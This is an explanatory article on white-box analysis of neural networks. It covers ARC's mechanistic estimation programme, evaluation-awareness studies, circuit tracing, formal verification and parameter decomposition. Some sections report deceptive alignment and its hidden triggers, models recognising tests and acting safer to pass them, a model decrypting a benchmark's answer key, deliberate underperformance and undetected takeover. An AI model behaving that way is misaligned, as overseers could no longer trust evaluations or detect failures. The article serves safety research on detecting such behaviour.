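# White-box algorithms for analysing what neural networks compute

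## What it means to analyse a network from its weights

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, that are set during training. Nobody can tell what a large network will do by looking at its weights, so people run it on many inputs and use the outputs as a guide to how it will behave on others. This is a black-box method, since it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A white-box method also uses the weights and the values that the network computes between input and output.

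The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning future AI systems with human interests, leads a white-box research programme. Its researchers want an algorithm that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples of that behaviour. The Center says on its website that it currently aims to outperform random sampling at understanding what networks output.

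### Layers, weights and a small network

The programme's most developed results concern multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. An MLP takes a list of numbers and alternates two operations. It multiplies the list by a weight matrix, a table of numbers, so that each entry of the new list is a weighted sum of the old entries. Then it applies a simple function to each entry separately, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU's kink at zero makes the network's average output hard to compute. Without ReLU, the whole network would reduce to a single matrix and the average would be trivial to compute.

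One round of both operations is a layer, and the length of the list is the network's width. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) write an MLP with two hidden layers as M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices and φ is a function such as ReLU.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

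z₁ = x₁  
z₂ = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂  
output = ReLU(ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂))

The network's weights are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first layer and 1 and −1 in the second. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.5, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0.2, so the output is 0.8. With both inputs equal to 1, z₂ rises to 1.4, so z₁ − z₂ is negative and the last ReLU outputs zero.

A network's average behaviour depends on the input distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. Here x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected output is the average of the output over that distribution. For the small network, the expected output is about 0.178 and the output's standard deviation is about 0.36. The output is exactly zero on roughly two-thirds of inputs.

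Many questions about a network become questions about an average once we apply a suitable scoring rule to its output. Training, for example, works on the expected loss, an average that measures how badly the network does its task. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a post of November 2025, gives another example, in which an AI model's outputs go to a "catastrophe detector", a second program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. If we treat the model and the detector as one big network, its expected output is the probability that the model does something catastrophic.

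### What sampling costs

The standard way to estimate an expected output is sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. A single run of the small network typically misses the true mean by about 0.36. Because the inputs are drawn independently, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel in the average. If one output has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. This is the mean squared error of the sampled average, and its square root, σ/√N, is the standard error, the typical size of the error.

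For the small network, 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.36/100, or 0.0036, about 2% of the mean. A million samples reduce it to 0.00036. Each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many samples.

Sampling is widely used because the σ/√N rule does not depend on how many inputs the network has or how complicated its internals are. For the same reason, sampling cannot take advantage of the network being simple, or of anything we know about it.

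Reading the weights can do much better when they have a structure that one can use. In the small network, doubling both inputs doubles the output, because both weighted sums and ReLU scale that way. One can therefore treat the length and direction of a random input separately, since they are independent for Gaussians. The average length is √(π/2), about 1.2533. For an input of length one at angle θ, z₁ is cos θ and z₂ is cos(θ − 53.13°), and the output is positive only between −90° and 26.57°. Integrating the output over that arc gives 2·sin(26.57°), or 0.8944, and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives an average of 0.1423. Multiplying this by the average length gives an expected output of 0.1784. This calculation doesn't require running the network, whereas sampling would take about 13 million runs to reach a standard error of 0.0001.

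Wu and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a definite integral. One can estimate the area under a curve by sampling random points, but using a formula for the area, where one exists, takes far less computation. They acknowledge that an exact formula is normally out of reach for a real network, but hope that approximations, like the first terms of a quickly converging series, may still outperform sampling for the same amount of computation.

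Much of the theory of neural networks describes what happens on average over all the random weights a network might have started with. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues instead takes the weights of one particular network and averages only over its inputs, which physicists call a "quenched" average. Changing the 0.6 in the small network to 0.5 changes the right answer, and an analysis from the weights has to reflect that.

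### Three unlikely conditions

Sampling works worst for rare events. If a detector returns 1 with a small probability p, the estimate from N samples has a standard error of about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. Until N reaches about 1/p, the estimate will usually be zero, and we cannot tell from a zero whether the event happens once in a billion runs or never.

*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how structure helps. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. Suppose also that someone has studied the model, the detector and the input distribution closely enough to know that the conditions are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, which would take some 32,000 years at a million runs a second. The Center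 estimates that someone who knows the structure would need only about three million runs, a million for each condition.

Three million is on the low side, since a million runs will contain one hit on average and may well contain none. Estimating the hit rate for each condition to within about 10% would take about a hundred million runs, but the gap is enormous with either figure.

Multiplying the probabilities saves work only because it assumes the conditions are independent, and the result can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose that one hidden cause makes all three conditions occur together. Each still has a probability of one in a million, and measuring each separately would give the same results as before, but the chance of a catastrophe is now 10⁻⁶, a trillion times greater. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities therefore needs a reason, based on how the system works, to think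 that there is no such cause. In the small network, we can tell from the weights whether z₁ and z₂ are independent. Both contain x₁, which gives them a correlation of 0.6. If the weights for z₂ had been 0 and 1, they would have been independent.

Real networks will not divide into parts so neatly. The Alignment Research Center calls its own example simplistic, and expects the structure inside trained networks to be far too complicated for a person to understand. It is therefore interested in algorithms that could use a description of that structure without anyone needing to understand it.

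### Why rare and hidden failures matter

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, explained the safety motive in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025). He is concerned about failures that are too rare for random sampling to detect but may become much more common when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so the failure hardly ever occurs on today's inputs but could occur all the time in 2032. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, meaning that the model behaves well during training or testing because it is pursuing some other goal.

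Testing can miss two kinds of failure, and more computing power helps with only one of them. A failure that occurs at random once in a billion runs will eventually turn up if there are enough runs. A failure that depends on whether the model detects that it is being tested may never turn up, because every run used to look for it is itself a test. Paul Christiano, the Center's founder, considers this a present concern. He argues in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that current systems already detect when they are being evaluated, and that a system whose main goal was to be deployed widely would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation.

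A white-box estimate might avoid this problem, because the rule that makes a model wait for 2032 has to be somewhere in the weights whether or not any test triggers it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center, presents this as the main advantage over black-box evaluation, since one could estimate how often a model fails catastrophically without finding an input on which it does. This is a hope for the finished method, and nobody has yet done it for a large trained model. A white-box estimate also still requires choosing an input distribution. If all the inputs in it look like tests, the estimate will only describe how the model behaves under test, however good the algorithm is.

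### The programme from 2022 to December 2026

The programme began with how mathematicians guess answers they cannot yet prove. They treat quantities as unrelated unless they see a reason to connect them, and this often gives them a good idea of the answer to a question about, say, prime numbers long before they have a proof. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues at the Center published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which posed the problem of making such heuristic arguments precise. Filan (2023), who interviewed co-author Mark Xu, connects the paper with a safety goal, since a formal account of heuristic reasoning might allow researchers to define, and then detect, cases in which something strange is happening inside a network. An appendix to the paper introduced an early form of the method that the Center now uses on MLPs.

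For some time after that the aim stayed broad. In a post from before 2025 the Alignment Research Center described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically. (The Center also used to house a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That group became METR, a separate organisation, and a former researcher on the theoretical side writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that the two had done completely separate work.)

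According to *Competing with sampling*, the Center's theoretical work had aimed to estimate quantities from structure but lacked a standard for judging whether a method was good enough. In 2025 the Center adopted as its standard the conjecture that an estimator should do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, which it named the matching sampling principle. This made the programme easier to judge from outside, since anyone can run both methods on the same network and compare the errors.

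In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published the first large result under the new standard, an algorithm that beats sampling on sufficiently wide MLPs with random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the larger project to a proof by induction, which settles a starting case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Untrained networks, whose weights are random, are part of the starting case. Training is the step that follows, and he expects it to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center has since launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest open to outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

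By early August 2026 Christiano had returned to the Center as executive director, after a period as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He still advises the agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but leading the Center is his primary role, according to the introduction to his lectures in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Rob Wiblin describes the Center's work there as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. Christiano puts the chance of such a failure, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, at 20 to 30%. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, a rough figure he repeated to reporters that autumn (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*).

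In the programme's latest setback, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that a conjecture stronger than the matching sampling principle is false. Sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of σ²/N, so adding up the errors for one run, two runs, three runs and so on gives σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The researchers had conjectured that a suitable estimator working from structure could always keep its total finite, which amounts to beating sampling by a logarithmic factor. They found such estimators for several problems. Shortly before they released the work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, in a collaboration between OpenAI and the Center. The Center's researchers checked the counterexample in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

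The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small piece of evidence against the agenda as a whole. But the word "mechanistic", which separates estimates deduced from structure from estimates that generalise from samples, still has no formal definition. If the stronger conjecture had been true, researchers could have done without one and searched for any estimator that strictly beats sampling, a purely formal target of the kind that AI systems handle well. The work took about a person-year, which the researchers now regard as a strategic mistake, because they could have foreseen that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems.

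## How weight-based analysis differs from testing and from human-readable interpretability

A company that wants to know how often its new model will delete a user's files without permission could run the model on many tasks and count the deletions. It could also look inside the model for the parts that lead to a deletion and try to understand them. If the Alignment Research Center's programme succeeds, the company could instead give the model's weights to an algorithm that estimates the rate. These approaches rely on different evidence, so they fail in different ways.

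### Running the model and counting

Behavioural testing is the standard approach. The company assembles tasks like the ones it expects from users, runs the model on them, and has a person or a second model judge whether each run contains an unauthorised deletion. If 12 of 10,000 runs do, the estimated rate is 0.12%, with a standard error of about 0.035%. The standard error covers only random sampling error. Applying the estimate to real users also requires assuming that the model behaves the same way with them as it did in the tests.

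This assumption is less reliable for models that can tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked questions such as whether the user wanted to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions, from a pool of 20, that worked best on a fifth of the data, and averaged the answers into a score.

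The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model in the study scored highest.

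Some of this may reflect writing style. When six models judged real-use records that the same six models had produced, the source model explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. The AUROC figures above do not correct for this. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it as in real use.

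The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that open-weight reasoning models behave much the same on benchmarks whether or not their written reasoning mentions a test. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that such remarks are associated with safer behaviour across models, and that they cause one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so reading their reasoning would not have revealed the effect.

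Recognition has also spoiled some tests outright. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, run on 1,266 problems from the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, twice identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It tried and failed another 16 times. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

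Access to a model's internals can partly correct for the model recognising that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, a technique known as steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

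The 8% figure may differ from the model's true rate in use. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, and Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to show that such a change comes from removing test awareness rather than from a side effect of the intervention. But other steering experiments also suggest that test awareness affects behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which changing the internal representation of test awareness changed how readily models complied with harmful requests.

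### Tracing circuits that people can read

The Sonnet researchers changed a model's behaviour without knowing much about how it worked. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually go further and look for the steps by which a model arrives at an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is one of the most detailed attempts.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its MLP layers process each token separately, and its attention layers move information between tokens. Individual units in the MLP layers tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, with many more units, called features. Training penalised the substitute for differing from the original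 layers' output on recorded text and for using too many features at once. The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on a typical token. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas, and a person can label it by reading the passages that activate it.

To study a prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. They also add error terms to correct the substitute's mistakes, so that its output exactly matches the original. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt and the error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows in a graph and remove the least important parts, which typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

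*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

The researchers checked the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step about Texas influences the answer.

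The method accounts for much less of the model as a whole. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the substitute in place and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from uninterpretable error terms. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful analyses cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

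A graph can also be wrong about the part it does explain, because the substitute may reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disabling features in the original model. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the influence that the graph predicted. They also applied the same disturbances to the rewritten calculation and the original, and the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graph doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

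*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* describes a transcoder applied to a toy network whose true workings were known. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced its multi-step calculation with a sum of single-step ones, which hid how the network reached its outputs. The penalty for using many features can encourage this substitution.

Circuit tracing could help the company understand why its model deleted files in one particular run. It would not tell the company how often this happens, unless someone traced a large number of runs and counted, which brings back sampling. Ameisen and colleagues did look for connections between features that hold across all prompts. They found many strong connections between features that are never active together in real text, so they used recorded activity to filter these out. A filter like that would probably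 also remove a mechanism that stays dormant until 2032, because the recordings would contain no sign of it. (Some interpretability researchers decompose the weights themselves instead of recorded activity.)

### An explanation that an algorithm reads

The Center's approach is meant to return the rate itself. The company would specify the distribution of tasks and a detector for unauthorised deletions. A search process would then produce an explanation, which is a formal string describing the structure of the model, the detector and the tasks. An estimator would use the explanation and the weights to calculate how often the detector fires.

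According to the Alignment Research Center, the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The Center says almost all other interpretability research aims to give people a partial understanding of a network, whereas it aims for a full understanding that an algorithm can use.

An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how a mechanistic estimator uses evidence differently from sampling. Suppose a network takes a string of 20 bits, giving 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. Then 100 inputs are checked, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator does not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones, so it keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest and returns 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001.

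If the network always outputs 1, sampling gives the right answer and the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. The Center answers that a regularity like this has a short explanation, and that the estimator could return 1 once it had that explanation. The method therefore depends on the explanation including all the structure that matters, whereas testing fails when untested cases differ from the tested ones.

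This is why Christiano, in the comments under *Returning to ARC*, says that the Center wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding rather than a rough approximation. He expects larger networks to need more computing power, but not to be explained in less detail, and he would give up on any method that scales worse than training. He concedes that the Center cannot yet do this for even the simplest networks, and says that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

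### What an unreadable explanation could reveal about a chess program

In August 2026 a reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like, given that no person could read it. He replied that it should let you predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. The prediction would require explanations of both players, since the result also depends on the opponent. An explanation might also help find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying what its good play depends on and then looking for positions where that condition fails.

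The reader then asked about a program that sometimes decides not to play well. With ordinary interpretability, a person might hope to find the program's goal and read it. Christiano answered that the word "trying" would never appear in the estimator's output. Instead, the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the program was not trying, because a full explanation has to include how trying leads to wins.

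Suppose the estimate is 90% from one position and 40% from another. The second position might just be harder. To find out whether the program is holding back, we would have to ask something else, such as how an equally strong program would do from the same position. With the estimator, answering a precise question takes less work, but someone still has to decide which question to ask.

Christiano applies the same idea to an AI system trying to take over. The estimator would be used to estimate how likely an investigation of the incident would be to find something horribly wrong, not whether the system had bad intentions. He expects that probability to spike when the attempt begins. He acknowledges that a system might take over in a way that no investigation would notice. One could instead estimate what a more drastic investigation would find with all the AI systems shut down, but he considers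 even this far from bulletproof.

Another commenter raised the more basic objection that the weights determine what a model computes, but not whether the result serves anyone's purposes. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter may be helpful or negligent, depending on facts outside both the instruction and the employee. Testing and circuit tracing have the same problem, since both need a person to decide what counts as a failure. The problem is easier to manage when people can look at unusual cases and revise that decision, whereas an estimator only returns a number for the definition it was given.

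### Partial understanding now or complete understanding later

Some interpretability researchers have concluded that at least most of the field should not aim for complete understanding. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. In late 2025 it announced that it had switched to "pragmatic" work, which means choosing a safety problem, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

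The team's reasons come largely from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, break a network's internal values into features, only a few of which are active at once. Google DeepMind had predicted that classifiers built on these features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features also failed to reproduce the original values exactly. The team saw no sign that this error would go away and could not say how much reducing it would help. In the Sonnet case, the features did no better than steering with a direction taken from a single pair of prompts.

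Google DeepMind also wants research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. It regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and thinks researchers should judge it by what it achieves on real tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), again using the Sonnet work as his example.

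In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda had already moved away from hoping for full reverse-engineering. On that view, picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should be enough to get by if other techniques cover the rest. That seems reasonable for common failures, which will show up in many runs. It is less reassuring for a failure that depends on one rare trigger, because the method could easily miss that trigger.

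*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that the pragmatic approach will crowd out understanding. Under this approach, interpretability has to beat black-box methods on the same tasks, despite having overhead that they avoid. Researchers will then keep the work that scored well, which may have done so without helping anyone understand how the model works.

The Center wants complete understanding but also accepts the demand for an objective measure, so its programme does not fit neatly on either side. Its estimators have to match or beat sampling using the same amount of compute. The programme falls short of the pragmatists in the systems it can handle. Steering helped with a safety audit of a commercial model in 2025, while the Center's best results so far are for networks with random weights.

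In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls ambitious interpretability quite similar to his own approach and says that people should assess the two in the same way, especially when the interpretability is meant to be strong enough to train a model against. He thinks the Center's version is significantly more likely to work, though he admits to being biased. He considers less ambitious interpretability useful, mostly for detecting misalignment or influencing how a model generalises, but thinks detection may leave developers with no good way to fix what they find. He told one commenter that both his approach and the traditional ambitious one are extremely hard, and that he understands why people are trying something more pragmatic.

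## Proven bounds and weight decompositions

Other researchers have built algorithms that work from a network's weights. Formal verifiers prove that a network obeys a given rule on every input in a given set. Compact proofs establish a lower bound on a network's average performance. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into smaller parts. It provides no proofs, but researchers have applied it to language models.

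### Bounding every input at once

A verifier works with a whole set of inputs. Suppose both inputs to the small network from the first section lie between −1 and 1. Interval propagation, the simplest method, computes a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, one layer at a time. Since z₁ equals x₁, it lies in [−1, 1], and z₂ = 0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ lies in [−1.4, 1.4]. After ReLU, the ranges are [0, 1] and [0, 1.4]. The difference ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is therefore at least 0 − 1.4 = −1.4 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

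These limits are correct, but the true range is only [−0.8, 1]. A value of −1.4 would require ReLU(z₁) to be 0 while ReLU(z₂) is 1.4. But z₂ reaches 1.4 only when x₁ is 1, and then ReLU(z₁) is also 1. Intervals lose this connection because they record a range for each number but not which inputs produce which values. In the small network, the error doesn't affect the output because the last ReLU turns every negative number into zero. In a deeper network, later layers would start from a range that was too wide and would usually widen it further.

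Linear relaxation keeps part of the connection by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. For z₂ between −1.4 and 1.4, ReLU(z₂) is never above the line (z₂ + 1.4)/2. ReLU(z₁) is never below the line 0.3·z₁. Putting these together gives

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) ≥ 0.3·x₁ − (0.6·x₁ + 0.8·x₂ + 1.4)/2 = −0.4·x₂ − 0.7

The x₁ terms cancel, and x₂ is at most 1, so the difference is at least −1.1. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line for ReLU(z₁). A slope of 0.3 gives the best bound here, while a slope of 0 gives −1.4 again. Modern verifiers search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

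A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If z₂ is negative, ReLU(z₂) is zero and the difference cannot be negative. If z₂ is positive, ReLU(z₂) is z₂, and a slope of 0.6 for the other line leaves −0.8·x₂, which is at least −0.8, the exact answer.

Splitting on every undecided ReLU gives the exact answer, but each split can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Choosing well which ReLUs to split on avoids most of these in practice. No method is likely to avoid them for every network, because exact verification is NP-hard: a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

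One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The expression ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. The sum of one such unit per clause is the number of failed clauses, and a few more ReLUs can check that each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether the sum ever reaches zero can therefore solve 3-SAT.

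### What verifiers can prove today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a yearly contest between verifiers. Its problems include 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, which help catch bugs in verifiers because the right answers are known in advance. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the rule in 1,982 and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. A deliberately basic tool without splitting solved 1,551.

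The 94% applies to problems that people chose with verifiers in mind. In many, the task is to determine whether an image classifier keeps the same label when every pixel changes by a small amount. Others concern 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The largest network has 138 million parameters, though some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were shrunk to two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The language problems concern a classifier with 128 hidden units whose input is 30 numbers summarising a sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces those numbers.

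Even the best tools can fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six such image classifiers. It ran out of time on 5% of the problems overall, and on 14% for the worst network.

The guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. The judges recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the boundary can change depending on which software runs the network. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

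For the Alignment Research Center's purposes, a bigger limitation is that verifiers determine only whether a model ever breaks a rule, while the Center wants to know how often it does. A verifier returns the same result for a model that fails on one input in 10¹⁸ as for one that fails on half of all inputs.

### Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that the Center funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on networks' average accuracy over a whole input distribution. Their task was Max-of-K, in which a network receives K whole numbers and has to output the largest. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random weights, on four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers had a single attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

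The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, so the largest number in the input gets most of the weight. The layer then copies that number to the output.

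They used this understanding to write 102 proof strategies, including the exhaustive one, and measured each proof's length by the computation it required. One strategy uses the structure of attention to show that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on a related sequence with four. This takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3% across the 151 models.

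To shorten the proof further, the researchers had to stop checking combinations of three numbers and instead bound different parts of the network separately. As with intervals, when two parts depend on the same number, their separate worst cases can require that number to have two different values at once. The researchers partly fixed this by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before bounding them, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

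| Proof | Approximate FLOPs | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts separately, after moving the shared effect | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without moving it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks' accuracy is the same in every row, so the percentages fall only because the proofs capture less of it. The bounds also depend on how well the interpretation fits the network. Some of the shorter proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as if it contained only one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. For proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds on the networks where this assumption was closer to true.

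The shortest proofs failed because of errors without any structure. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring everything else does little harm. But the score matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and a shorter proof has to simplify each one separately. Each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proven accuracy worthless.

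A hundred errors of size 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random and independent. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it also proves that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers, and they suggest settling for what happens in typical cases.

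The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post released alongside the proofs, describes a way to estimate the same model's accuracy that roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. The network is small enough to check its true accuracy by running every input, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it works where such checking is impossible.

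### Splitting the weights into parts

The compact proofs relied on people to work out what the network was doing, whereas parameter decomposition tries to find a network's working parts automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) writes a network's full list of weights as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, chosen so that on any given input, most of them have no effect. The method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more robust and applied it to slightly larger models.

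The company Goodfire led work on the next version, VPD, which decomposes a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form u·vᵀ. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with v and adds that multiple of u to the output. In the running example, one could split the small network's first weight matrix into a piece that computes z₁ and a piece that computes z₂.

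A second network learns to predict how much each piece matters at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. If the prediction is right, scaling the piece by any factor between g and 1 hardly changes the model's output, so a piece with g = 0 can be removed at that token. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces matter at a time and each piece matters rarely. It also penalises any change in the model's output when the pieces are scaled down. Some of the scaling factors are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

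The pieces classed as unimportant must be removable in any combination without changing the output. In the small network, when both inputs are 1, z₁ is 1, z₂ is 1.4 and the output is 0. Removing only the z₂ piece raises the output to 1, so that piece was lowering the output, even though removing both pieces leaves the output at 0. Without this requirement, a decomposition could use a separate piece for every training example and reproduce every output without describing how the network works.

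The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces in active use, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the first character of an emoticon, which activates several pieces. The researchers rewrote one of these so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. They acknowledge choosing an example that suited the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

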